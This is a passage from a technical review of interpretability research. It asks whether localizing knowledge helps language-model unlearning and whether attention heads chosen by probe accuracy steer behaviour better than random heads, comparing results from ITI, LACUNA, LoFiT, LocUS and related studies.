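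### Erasing knowledge from a known location

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether even perfect localization would help. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictitious authors, and made a tenth of it the forget set. Their unit of localization was the value vector. An MLP's second matrix contains thousands of these vectors, and the MLP's output is their weighted sum.

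They first compared three existing localization methods with random selection, applying NPO to 10% of the value vectors in each case. One method, Activations, selects the vectors that contribute most to the MLPs' outputs on the forget set. The other two, MemFlex and WAGLE, use gradients to look for weights that matter for forgetting and interfere little with retention.

Unlearning methods are hard to compare at a single point because one may have forgotten more and another retained more. Lee and colleagues therefore mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%, which gave a curve of retention against forgetting. They scored each method by the area under that curve and by the quality of forgetting at the point where the model has lost 5% of its general usefulness. Higher is better for both scores, and the second is negative, so closer to zero is better.

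| Value vectors trained | Area, Llama-3.1-8B | Forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B | Area, OLMo2-7B | Forgetting, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Randomly chosen vectors did best in every column. In two follow-up tests, one with fewer vectors and one with another objective, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random choice (by 0.005 each time) but did worse on the second score.

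The localization methods might simply have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues controlled where the model learned the forget set:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, updating all its weights. This model never saw the forget set, so it served as the ideal result of unlearning.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and taught the model the forget set by updating only those.
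3. They unlearned the forget set twice, once by updating the same vectors (the oracle condition) and once by updating a different random 10%.

They repeated this with four unlearning objectives, two models and five random seeds. None of the 16 comparisons between the oracle and random conditions showed a significant difference, with every p-value above 0.3. The oracle had the better average in nine and the random vectors in seven, about what chance would give. The average areas never differed by more than 0.007.

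All four objectives let the optimizer reach the desired result in many ways, so they might fail to take advantage of knowing the location. Lee and colleagues tested this by training the model to match, at each layer, the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. Updating the random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as updating the vectors that had learned the data.

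The experiment is strong evidence that localization errors are not the only reason localized unlearning fails. But Lee and colleagues did not test whether the knowledge came back in another format or after retraining, which is where the choice of site made a difference in Guo and colleagues' sports experiments. The model had also learned the retain set with all its weights, so the oracle vectors presumably held as much of the knowledge to be kept as any others. Updating only those vectors offered no obvious way to protect it.

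### Building a ground truth

A test like this can't use weights chosen by another localization method as its ground truth. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that this would be circular, since it only measures whether the two methods agree. For example, two forms of output tracing could agree on the parts that extract an answer and both miss the parts that look it up. The same problem affects tests that check whether unlearning changed the parameters thought to hold a concept. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that existing unlearning methods barely changed such parameters, while directly deleting them removed the knowledge and made it harder to extract. The deletion result supports their localization, but it doesn't show that they found every place that stores the knowledge.

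LACUNA chooses where knowledge should be stored before the model sees the data. Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 invented personal profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own 5% of the weights, picked at random from across the model. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Text about a profile could update only its group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. Three groups made up the forget set, and the other three made up the retain set. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorize the profiles well enough to be useful.

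Boglioni and colleagues scored every weight by how much unlearning had changed it or by how far that change had reversed what the model learned from the profiles. They report how well these scores identify the weights assigned to the forget set as an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and for each method they used the score that gave the best result.

They tested three existing methods and a fourth called OracleGrad. AlphaEdit is a successor to MEMIT that edits a few early to middle layers. MemFlex uses gradients to select modules and trains only those. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, applied here without localization. OracleGrad is given the correct weights and updates only those, lowering the probability of the forget-set answers while training on the retain set. The table shows the results for erasing email addresses from the 7-billion-parameter model.

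| Method | Forgotten tokens still produced | Probability of retained answers | Change in MMLU, points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 1.5% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | 0.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | 100.0% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 99.9% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

OracleGrad was the only method that made the models forget the addresses without serious damage elsewhere. Its high AUROC follows from its design. Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on other personal data and prompting them 200 times about each forgotten profile. For email addresses, this recovered a large part of the forget set after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, less after SimNPO, and least after OracleGrad. They take this as evidence that precise localization leads to real erasure.

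However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad and SimNPO also have different objectives. Boglioni and colleagues report no control that runs OracleGrad's objective on a random set of weights of the same size. When Lee and colleagues included this kind of control, the apparent advantage of knowing the location disappeared. LACUNA also keeps the forget and retain profiles in separate weights, so updating only the forget set's weights leaves the retained profiles' weights unchanged. This could give the oracle a real advantage that it lacked in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but ordinary models may not separate their knowledge so neatly.

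Precision wasn't necessary for robustness either. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, even though its AUROC was still below 0.52.

The low scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex are also weak evidence about whether those methods choose good layers or modules. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the assigned weights at random, so every layer has about the same share of them, and no choice of layers could raise the AUROC much above 0.5. The same would be true of causal tracing, which they did not run.

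### Localization, erasure method or test of success?

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how studies test success. In the sports experiment, the same trained models look equivalent on the original prompt and very different in multiple choice. Lee and colleagues found no benefit, while Guo and colleagues found greater robustness. Both can be right because they measured different things.

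The localization method also matters. When Guo and colleagues kept the objective and the number of trained weights the same, fact lookup still did much better than attribution patching on multiple-choice questions. But studies don't agree on which layers are best. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that unlearning worked best in the middle to late layers and worse in the early ones, whereas the lookup sites in the sports experiment were in early layers.

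Output tracing can also succeed. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing to choose which layers to train in image-and-text models that had learned facts about invented people. They used NPO without a retain set to train the quarter of the MLP layers with the strongest traces, and compared the results with those from training equally large sets of other MLP layers. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly.

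| Layers trained | People to forget | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Whole language model | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| MLPs with the strongest traces | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLPs with middling traces | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| MLPs with the weakest traces | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Random MLPs | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention layers around the tracing peak | 74.0% | 76.5% |

The layers with the strongest traces beat both the middling layers and the whole language model on both forgetting and retention, which is good evidence for choosing them. The comparison with random layers is less informative because training those layers destroyed the model's ability to answer. The random layers might have done better with gentler training, and Lee and colleagues compared whole curves to avoid this problem. The results for the attention layers show that a strong trace is not enough on its own.

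Ko and colleagues also tested where the knowledge was stored by copying weights from a model that could answer questions about the people into one that could not. Copying only the MLP weights produced about 80% of the effect of copying both MLP and attention weights, which supports their choice of MLPs without relying on tracing. Their complete method also resisted relearning better than NPO applied to the whole model. Retraining on some of the people whose information had been erased raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 2.3 points with their method, compared with 8.7 points with NPO. But their method also includes an extra loss that preserves the model's descriptions of the images, so location may not explain the whole difference.

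The erasure method can matter more than where a fact is stored. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B synthetic facts through known sets of parameters, comparing the model's own weights with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model. Their localization score identified where the facts were stored with an AUROC of 0.981. But when they erased 36 facts with NPO, LoRA gave the better result for 35 of them, while the storage location was the better place to intervene for only 17, so always choosing LoRA would have worked much better than following the localization score.

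The best weights to train may also depend on the objective. Qian and colleagues selected equal-sized sets of weights for NPO and for SimNPO on a version of TOFU, and the two sets shared only about a quarter of their members. Random selection again did well, ranking third among ten baseline methods under both objectives, ahead of WAGLE, MemFlex and a method based on activation patching, the technique behind causal tracing.

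None of these studies settles whether knowing the true location makes erasure more robust. That would require comparing erasure in the weights that hold the knowledge with erasure in an equal number of random weights, using the same objective for both, and then running a relearning attack on each. Lee and colleagues made this comparison but did not follow it with an attack. Boglioni and colleagues ran an attack, but not as part of such a comparison.

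## Are the attention heads with the most accurate probes the best ones to steer?

Choosing attention heads by probe accuracy rests on the same assumption as choosing layers by causal tracing. In Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), Li and colleagues steered only the heads of LLaMA-7B whose truthfulness probes were most accurate. These heads clearly work better than random ones when the steering vectors are mean differences, but random heads often work about as well when researchers train the vectors to be as effective as possible. Probe accuracy therefore seems to predict where a mean difference makes a good steering vector, but this does not show that those heads control truthfulness.

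### How Inference-Time Intervention works

On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues found a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of their probes and the accuracy of LLaMA-7B's own answers. They concluded that the model's activations contain information that its answers often fail to reflect. ITI tries to close the gap in four steps:

1. Train a probe on the output of each of the 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers). Each output is a vector of 128 numbers.
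2. Rank the heads by probe accuracy on held-out answers and keep the top K.
3. For each of these heads, compute the mean difference between true and false answers and rescale it to length 1.
4. While the model writes an answer, add a multiple of that vector to the head's output at every new token.

Without steering, the heads of a layer turn the residual stream x into x + Σₕ QₕAttₕ(Pₕx). ITI changes this to

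x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ(Attₕ(Pₕx) + ασₕθₕ).

The sum runs over the layer's 32 heads. The matrix Pₕ reduces the residual stream's 4,096 numbers to the head's 128, Attₕ is the attention step that brings in information from other tokens, and Qₕ maps the result back to 4,096 numbers. The vector θₕ is the rescaled mean difference from step 3, or zero if the head is not among the top K. σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θₕ, and α is the strength, the same for every head. An α of 15 shifts each selected head's activations by 15 standard deviations along θₕ.

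The added term doesn't depend on the prompt, so in each layer it amounts to one constant vector. Li and colleagues note that one could store it permanently in the model's bias terms, which are constants a layer adds to its output.

They tried a range of values for K and α on a tenth of the questions and settled on K = 48 heads and a strength of α = 15. Their main score is the share of answers that a fine-tuned GPT-3 model classifies as true, multiplied by the share that a second one classifies as informative. Without the second factor, a model could get a perfect score by answering "I have no comment" to everything. They also report multiple-choice accuracy, which is how often the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

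ITI raised the main score of Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. In one published example, the unsteered answer to a question about smashing a mirror is seven years of bad luck, and the steered answer is that the pieces will break.

### Selected heads, all heads or single coordinates

To test whether selection helps, Li and colleagues compared steering the top heads in LLaMA-7B with steering every head and with steering individual numbers, or coordinates, in the heads' outputs. To choose the coordinates, they trained a single probe on the outputs of all the heads joined together and took those with the largest probe weights, matching the number of coordinates in the selected heads. They tuned α separately for each method.

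The last row of the table comes from a related test that replaced the mean differences at the selected heads with random vectors. The KL column measures the side effects of steering by how far it shifts the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

| What they steered | α | True × informative | True | Multiple choice | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% | 0 |
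| All heads | 5 | 35.4% | 37.1% | 28.3% | 0.08 |
| Single coordinates | 15 | 39.2% | 55.3% | 28.7% | 1.95 |
| Selected heads | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Selected heads, random vectors | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 0.02 |

The selected heads did best on the main score. Steering single coordinates produced more true answers but disrupted the model far more. Dividing the main score by the share of true answers implies that only about 71% of answers were informative with single coordinates, compared with 94% with the selected heads.

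The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. On multiple choice, the three methods are within half a point of each other. On the main score, Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0495 over five runs for the selected heads. If that is a fraction, as the corresponding multiple-choice figures imply, it is about 5 percentage points, more than the 3.1-point lead over single coordinates.

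The test also has no control that steers randomly chosen heads. It shows that steering a few heads strongly works better than steering all of them weakly, but 48 heads chosen at random might have worked just as well. Li and colleagues added their random vectors at the selected heads, so those vectors don't test whether the choice of heads matters.

### Selected heads against random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, added the missing control, which was to steer randomly chosen heads. They first repeated ITI on Alpaca-7B with the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. (They describe the original method as editing 16 heads, although Li and colleagues chose 48.) Then they drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed their mean differences in the same way, and steered each set at a range of strengths.

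The selected heads scored much higher than the random sets on truth times informativeness (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The exact p-value deserves little weight, because with 16 random sets, a test that only counted how many matched the selected one could not give a value below 1 in 17. A value this small must depend on further assumptions about the scores. Part of the selected heads' lead may also come from the layers they are in. Li and colleagues found the most accurate probes mainly in the early to middle layers, whereas the random heads came from the whole model. Drawing random heads from the same layers would have separated the effect of layer from the effect of probe accuracy.

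Wang and Veitch point out a confound that weakens this result as evidence that the selected heads are special. A head's probe and steering vector come from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe also tends to get a poor vector. Steering such a head may fail because the vector is mostly noise, even if a different vector would work there.

A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a head's activations vary equally in all 128 directions, with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages for true and false answers are a distance d apart. If half the answers are true, the best possible probe has an accuracy of Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best of Li and colleagues' probes reached an accuracy of 83.3%, which corresponds to d = 1.93. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to d = 0.25.

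Half of TruthfulQA, the amount that Li and colleagues used to compute each vector, contains roughly 1,300 true and 1,700 false answers. Estimating the mean difference from a sample of this size adds random error with a typical length of √(128(1/1300 + 1/1700)), or about 0.42. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, is about d/√(d² + 0.42²):

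| Probe accuracy | Shift d | Similarity of estimated to true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | 1.93 | 0.98 |
| 55% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

These figures are only rough, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others and several answers to one question are not independent. But they show that the head with the best probe gets a vector with little noise, while a head at chance gets a random one. ITI rescales every vector to the same length, so it applies the random one just as strongly. In Li and colleagues' test, random vectors raised the score only from 30.5% to 31.2%. Steering a random head with a mean difference should therefore do little, whether or not that head could control truthfulness.

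The same reasoning may explain why steering all heads did worse than steering a few. Most of the added vectors would have been noisy, which could be why the best strength was only 5.

### Training the best possible edit

To remove the confound, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit at each set of heads, whatever the activation averages there. They paired each true answer y⁺ to a question x with a false answer y⁻ and trained the edit with a method called IPO, which is normally used to align models with human preferences. It minimizes the sum over all pairs of

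[log( (π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) / (π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ) − 1/(2τ)]².

Here π is the probability the edited model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The logarithm measures how far the edit has shifted the model's preference toward the true answer. Training pulls the logarithm toward the target 1/(2τ), and overshooting the target also raises the loss, which limits how far the model drifts. Wang and Veitch used values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.5 the target is 1, so the edit should multiply the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false one's by about 2.7. At 0.1 the target is 5, and the factor is about 148.

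They then restricted the edit to chosen heads. Let o be the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, joined into one vector of 4,096 numbers, and let W be the matrix that maps them into the residual stream. The unedited heads add Wo. The edited layer adds

Wo + (a·o)Wb,

where a and b are trained vectors. The vector b plays the role of the steering vector. It has a block of 128 numbers for each head, and Wang and Veitch set every block to zero except those of the chosen heads. The number a·o sets the strength. ITI uses a fixed strength, whereas this one changes with the layer's activations at every token. The edit is equivalent to adding the matrix Wbaᵀ to W, a rank-one change like the one ROME makes to an MLP.

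To set an upper limit, they first trained rank-one changes to the output matrices W in every layer, without restricting them to particular heads. These changes balanced truth and informativeness almost perfectly, far better than ITI did. This reversed Li and colleagues' finding that steering all heads brings no further benefit, which suggests that the vectors they used were the weakness in their test.

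Optimized edits at the 16 selected heads came close to this upper limit, but optimized edits at the 16 random sets, where mean-difference edits had mostly failed, were often just as good. Without the random-set results, the success at the selected heads would be about the strongest support an editing experiment could give to the claim that truthfulness is located in those heads.

Sixteen heads might be enough to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch picked 24 heads at random and optimized an edit at each one separately. Five of them matched the upper limit, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

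### Does the optimized edit test location fairly?

The comparison of 16-head sets has a ceiling effect, as the ROME rewrite score did. The random sets show that an optimized edit does not need accurate probes, but scores near the top of the scale could hide real differences between sites.

Single-head edits are further from the ceiling, and the choice of head did matter there, since 19 of the 24 failed. However, this experiment doesn't show whether heads with accurate probes succeed more often than others. A random draw of 24 from 1,024 heads contains on average only about one of the top 48, so we would expect few or none of the five successful heads to have high accuracy, and none did. Their success does show that an accurate probe isn't necessary. Testing whether it helps would require running the same optimization separately on each of the top heads and comparing the success rate with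 5 in 24. Some of the failures may also come from training rather than the head itself, because edits with fewer heads needed a higher learning rate. Wang and Veitch used a rate 20 times higher for single heads than for all heads.

Another weakness is that, as Wang and Veitch describe the edit, only b is restricted to the chosen heads, while a still reads the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit that writes through one random head can therefore adjust its strength using a neighbouring head with a very accurate probe. Sixteen random heads fall in about 13 layers on average, so editing them trains about 53,000 numbers for reading and only 2,048 for writing. Wang and Veitch mention that the strength could be constant instead, but they let it vary because they wanted the best possible edit.

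The result thus shows that edits at many places can make the model truthful. The successful edits may still use information from the heads that the probes identified. An edit with constant strength would be a more relevant test for someone choosing where to add a fixed vector.

Yin, Ye and Durrett made that comparison in *LoFiT* (2024), before Wang and Veitch published theirs. They trained one constant vector for each chosen head and added it at every token, so the edit could not use information from other heads. For truthfulness, they trained on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA. They compared several ways of choosing 3% of the heads, including by probe accuracy and at random. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA.

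| Vectors and heads | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.5% | 28.4% | 29.1% |
| Mean differences, heads with the best probes | 29.7% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Trained vectors, heads with the best probes | 56.7% | 57.1% | 56.5% |
| Trained vectors, random heads | 55.2% | 46.6% | 54.3% |

The choice of vector mattered much more than the choice of heads. In every model, trained vectors at random heads beat mean-difference vectors at the heads with the best probes by at least 13 points. In Gemma-7B and Llama 2-13B, trained vectors at random heads also achieved more than 90% of the gain they achieved at the probe-selected heads. In Llama 2-7B they achieved only 63%, which suggests that the choice of heads can still matter when the vector is good.

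The advantage also depends on the task. On MQuAKE, which tests reasoning from counterfactual facts, the probe-selected heads beat random ones by 2 to 8 points. On CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relationships, the random heads did better by 1 to 3 points in all three models.

*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast with a different ranking of heads. With mean-difference vectors, replacing the probe-selected heads with REAL's selection raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA by a relative 10% to 82% in seven models. With trained vectors, replacing the heads chosen by Yin and colleagues' method raised it by less than 3% in three models. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two comparisons have different baselines and REAL also adjusts the steering strength for each head. But it fits the idea that selecting heads helps mainly by avoiding heads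 with poor mean-difference vectors.

### The advantage on multiple choice

With optimized edits, the probe-selected heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment still scored slightly better than random heads, but only on multiple choice, and the gap was narrower than with mean differences. This fits Yin and colleagues' results, also from multiple choice, where the probe-selected heads led in all three models.

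Multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of answers that the dataset supplies, though the model might never write any of them when it answers freely. An edit can make a true answer more probable than a false one without changing what the model writes, because both answers remain very unlikely. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probe-selected heads may have a special role in what the model "knows" but not in what it says. They add that their results are not rigorous evidence even for this.

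The probes learned to separate true from false answers that were supplied to the model, and multiple-choice questions test almost the same distinction. A simpler explanation may be that heads chosen with these probes have an advantage on multiple choice without playing any wider role in the model's knowledge.

### One model and one dataset

Wang and Veitch tested one 7-billion-parameter model on one narrow dataset, TruthfulQA. Many of its true answers deny what the question assumes (for example, nothing in particular happens if you smash a mirror). An optimized edit might raise the score partly by making the model deny assumptions in general, and edits at many heads could easily have that effect. Wang and Veitch did not test their edits on other kinds of questions, so edits at the selected heads may still generalize better than edits at other heads. Similarly, in the sports experiment on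 unlearning, training sites that looked equivalent on the original prompt differed greatly when the format changed.

Random heads do badly in some other settings. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which deals with conflicts between instructions of different priority, reports that steering a random half of the heads worked much worse than steering heads selected by ranking their direct contribution to the output. It also made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads that the ranking left out worked even worse. Heads can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to steer, even if probe accuracy is a poor measure of the difference.

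ITI's success also varies between models. Besides Gemma-7B in the table above, it lowered multiple-choice accuracy in several newer models that Zhan and colleagues tested. The score fell from 40.2% to 24.5% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 38.6% to 36.7% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. Choosing the heads with the most accurate probes therefore did not guarantee that adding a mean difference to them would help.

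### When too many probes are accurate

Ranking heads by probe accuracy is informative only if the accuracies differ by more than chance would produce. In Li and colleagues' main experiments, the held-out set for ranking heads contained roughly 590 answers. With that many answers, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the order of heads whose accuracies differ by a point or two is largely due to chance.

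On easier tasks, too many heads can tie for the highest probe accuracy for the ranking to be useful. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied ITI to five simple instructions, such as writing in lowercase or using only one sentence, in *RealControlBench*, a set of tests for steering methods. Each probe used one head's output to detect whether the prompt contained the instruction. In Qwen3-8B, between 643 and 745 of the 1,152 heads had probes that were 100% accurate on 40 held-out examples. ITI had to choose the best 48, so its choice depended on how the program broke ties.

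With those heads steered, the model followed the missing instruction and answered the question properly in 3.2% of cases on average, exactly as often as without steering. Four methods that add a vector to the residual stream reached 38% to 39%, and stating the instruction in the prompt reached 95.6%. ITI never succeeded on the instruction to end with a fixed sentence, even though 650 heads had perfect probes for it. Every other steering method also scored zero on that instruction, so this result is weak evidence about the choice of heads.

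Cai and colleagues suggest that the probes picked up superficial traces of the instruction's wording, which many heads could pass along without helping to carry out the instruction. They show that perfect probe accuracy can coincide with no steering effect, but they did not test random heads or trained vectors, so their results don't establish whether other heads would have worked better. Saturation is less extreme in other tasks, but *LocUS* (2026), which compares ITI with another head ranking in nine combinations of model and task, also reports high probe accuracy across many heads and layers.

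### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Researchers often take a successful edit as evidence that they identified the right site. The more often the same edit would succeed at a random site, the weaker that evidence is.

The single-head results allow a rough estimate of how strongly a successful edit suggests that a head controls truthfulness. Suppose that some heads do control truthfulness and that an optimized edit at such a head always works. Since it also works at about 5 in 24 random heads, a success multiplies the odds that a given head controls truthfulness by at most about five. Odds of 1 to 100, for example, would rise to about 1 to 20. With only 24 heads, the true success rate at random heads could plausibly lie between 9% and 40%, so the factor could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 11. For sets of 16 heads, random choices often succeed, so the factor must be much closer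 to one and a success is hardly any evidence.

Failed edits can be more informative than successful ones. If even an optimized edit at a site doesn't change the behaviour, that is a reason to think the site doesn't control it, provided the edit was trained properly. A failed mean-difference edit doesn't support that conclusion, because the vector may have been wrong.

What a successful edit confirms also depends on what localization means. The weakest meaning is that an edit at the site can change the behaviour, which a successful edit proves by definition. The strongest is that the site is the only one, or at least a necessary one. Wang and Veitch argue that monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads requires this stronger sense, since changes elsewhere could otherwise alter the behaviour unnoticed. Five separate heads work equally well, so none of them is the only site. One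 could still be necessary, because adding a vector at one head doesn't show what would happen if another were removed. Wang and Veitch allow for useful meanings between these extremes, but they see none that would apply to a site that works no better than a random one.

They conclude more broadly that successful edits alone can never establish where a behaviour is located, whatever the behaviour and however the site was found. One counterexample is enough to support that conclusion, but it doesn't show that localization usually fails, or that it would be uninformative if a site clearly beat random sites under optimized edits.

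An edit that looks successful may not have changed the intended property. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered models that judged whether behaviour in a social situation was taboo, normal or expected. They computed the steering vectors from prompts in which, for example, C stood for "expected", then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. If steering had controlled the judgment, it should have favoured whichever letter now stood for "expected". With an ITI-style method that chose heads by probe accuracy, it instead favoured the old letter more strongly in all three models they report, though it would have looked successful in those models if tested only with the original letters. They had dropped a fourth model because steering its selected heads brought no gain even with the original letters.

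*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used stricter controls, though for removing heads rather than steering them. In a model with 144 heads, it selected the five whose removal most affected a copying task, then measured their effect again on new examples. The average effect was 0.412 nats (nats measure differences in log probability), compared with 0.029 for random sets of heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 fully random sets had as large an effect as the selected heads.

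The selected heads therefore mattered for copying, and the layers they were in did not explain the effect. A further control compared the effect on copying with the effect on an arithmetic task. The difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads, within the range of −0.130 to 0.163 that covered 90% of the random sets. The comparisons with random heads showed that these five heads were important to the model, but not that their role was specific to copying.

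## Do other ways of ranking attention heads pick better ones?

Some rankings find heads that steer better than the heads with the most accurate probes. The clearest gains come from ranking heads by what they add to the model's output. But many of these comparisons include few random heads or none. In the study with the most careful random controls, the selected heads steered no better than random heads from the same layers.

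Probe accuracy is still a common rule for ranking heads, and *IDEEA* (2026) uses it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead sets each head's output to zero in turn, measures how much the model's uncertainty changes over 300 fact-checking examples, and steers the 100 heads with the largest change. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) keeps the heads whose key vectors (which determine how much attention a token receives) differ most between relevant and irrelevant text.

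### Fit to words in the output vocabulary

*LocUS* ranks heads by how well a short list of words accounts for their outputs:

1. It compares examples with and without the property and keeps about 140 words whose frequencies differ most.
2. It looks up each word in the model's output matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. This gives the direction that raises that word's score.
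3. It approximates each head's outputs by weighted sums of at most 50 of these directions, using the same ones for every example.

The head's score is 1 − ‖Y − UC‖²/‖Y‖², where Y contains the head's outputs, U the word directions and C the weights. The score is 1 if the words reproduce the outputs exactly and 0 if they reproduce none of them. LocUS selects heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average. This selected 32 to 49 of the roughly 1,000 heads in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For film reviews, the best words for one high-scoring head included "terrible" and "wonderful", but those for another were "film", "movie" and "story". The ranking can therefore select heads related to the topic of the examples as well as heads related to the property.

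The full method also constrains the steering vector at each selected head, keeping only the part of the mean difference that lies along the directions of at most 20 words.

*LocUS* compares this with ITI, which picked the same number of heads by probe accuracy. The table below also includes steering in every layer with ordinary mean differences, and versions of LocUS that only constrain the vectors or only select heads. Toxicity is the percentage of responses a classifier labels toxic, and sentiment is the percentage of continuations a classifier labels positive. Sycophancy is a score from 0 to 100. Lower is better throughout.

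| Task and model | No steering | Every layer | Every layer, constrained | ITI | LocUS heads only | Full LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral-7B | 23.7 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 10.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Toxicity, deepseek-7b | 24.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 33.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Toxicity, Llama-8B | 13.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 14.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Sentiment, Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 25.4 | 0.8 | 44.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Sentiment, deepseek-7b | 65.8 | 36.5 | 2.9 | 20.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
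| Sentiment, Llama-8B | 67.5 | 31.8 | 26.4 | 18.5 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | 66.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 58.5 | 59.3 | 52.0 |
| Sycophancy, deepseek-7b | 57.0 | 41.5 | 55.9 | 37.4 | 31.5 | 14.9 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-8B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 83.8 |

Full LocUS beat ITI in eight of the nine cases. The exception was sycophancy in Llama-8B, which no method reduced. ITI increased toxicity in two models, including deepseek-7b, where it rose from 24.1% to 33.2%. Adding mean differences in every layer of deepseek-7b cut toxicity to 4.2%, so the problem seems to lie in how ITI applied them. The cause could be its choice of heads, or it could be too high a strength, since the weakest setting tried for ITI was 5.

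*LocUS* attributes its advantage to the difference between detecting a property and writing it to the residual stream. Probes were accurate at many heads, but only a few heads had outputs that closely matched the word list. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) also found that readable information was spread across many heads. Its probes for whether an answer is correct needed 526 of 960 heads to reach 80% of the total predictive signal.

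### Selecting heads or constraining the vector?

The fairest test of the ranking is to compare ITI with the version of LocUS that only selects heads, because both add ordinary mean differences to the same number of heads. The heads LocUS selected did better than ITI's in seven of nine cases and were less than a point behind in the other two.

Selecting heads also beat steering every layer in all nine cases, and *LocUS* attributes most of the method's gain to selection. The table supports this for sentiment in deepseek-7b, where selection lowered the positive rate from 36.5% to 1.3% and the constraint then lowered it to 0.7%. But for sycophancy in the same model, selection lowered the score by 10 points and the constraint lowered it by another 16.6. In four of the nine cases, adding the constraint to the selected heads made the result worse.

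Constraining the vectors can also work well without selecting any heads. In Mistral-7B, constrained vectors in every layer reduced positive sentiment to 0.8%, about the same as full LocUS. They also damaged the model's fluency less, as measured by perplexity (which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text). Perplexity on the openings of Wikipedia articles rose from 6.8 to 7.9 with the constraint alone and to 11.6 with full LocUS.

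LocUS's lead over ITI is harder to interpret because LocUS also raised perplexity more. Full LocUS raised it by 14% to 91%, with the largest increase, from 10.7 to 20.4, in the sycophancy test on deepseek-7b. ITI never raised it by more than 13%. Part of LocUS's lead may therefore come from steering more strongly. However, LocUS barely changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, whereas ITI lowered the score by 3.5 points when steering sentiment in Llama-8B.

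A stable MMLU score is weak evidence that a steered model still writes well. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered models toward personas such as "evil" or "humorous" and found that MMLU scores hardly changed even when the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent. Perplexity did not reliably track the loss of coherence either.

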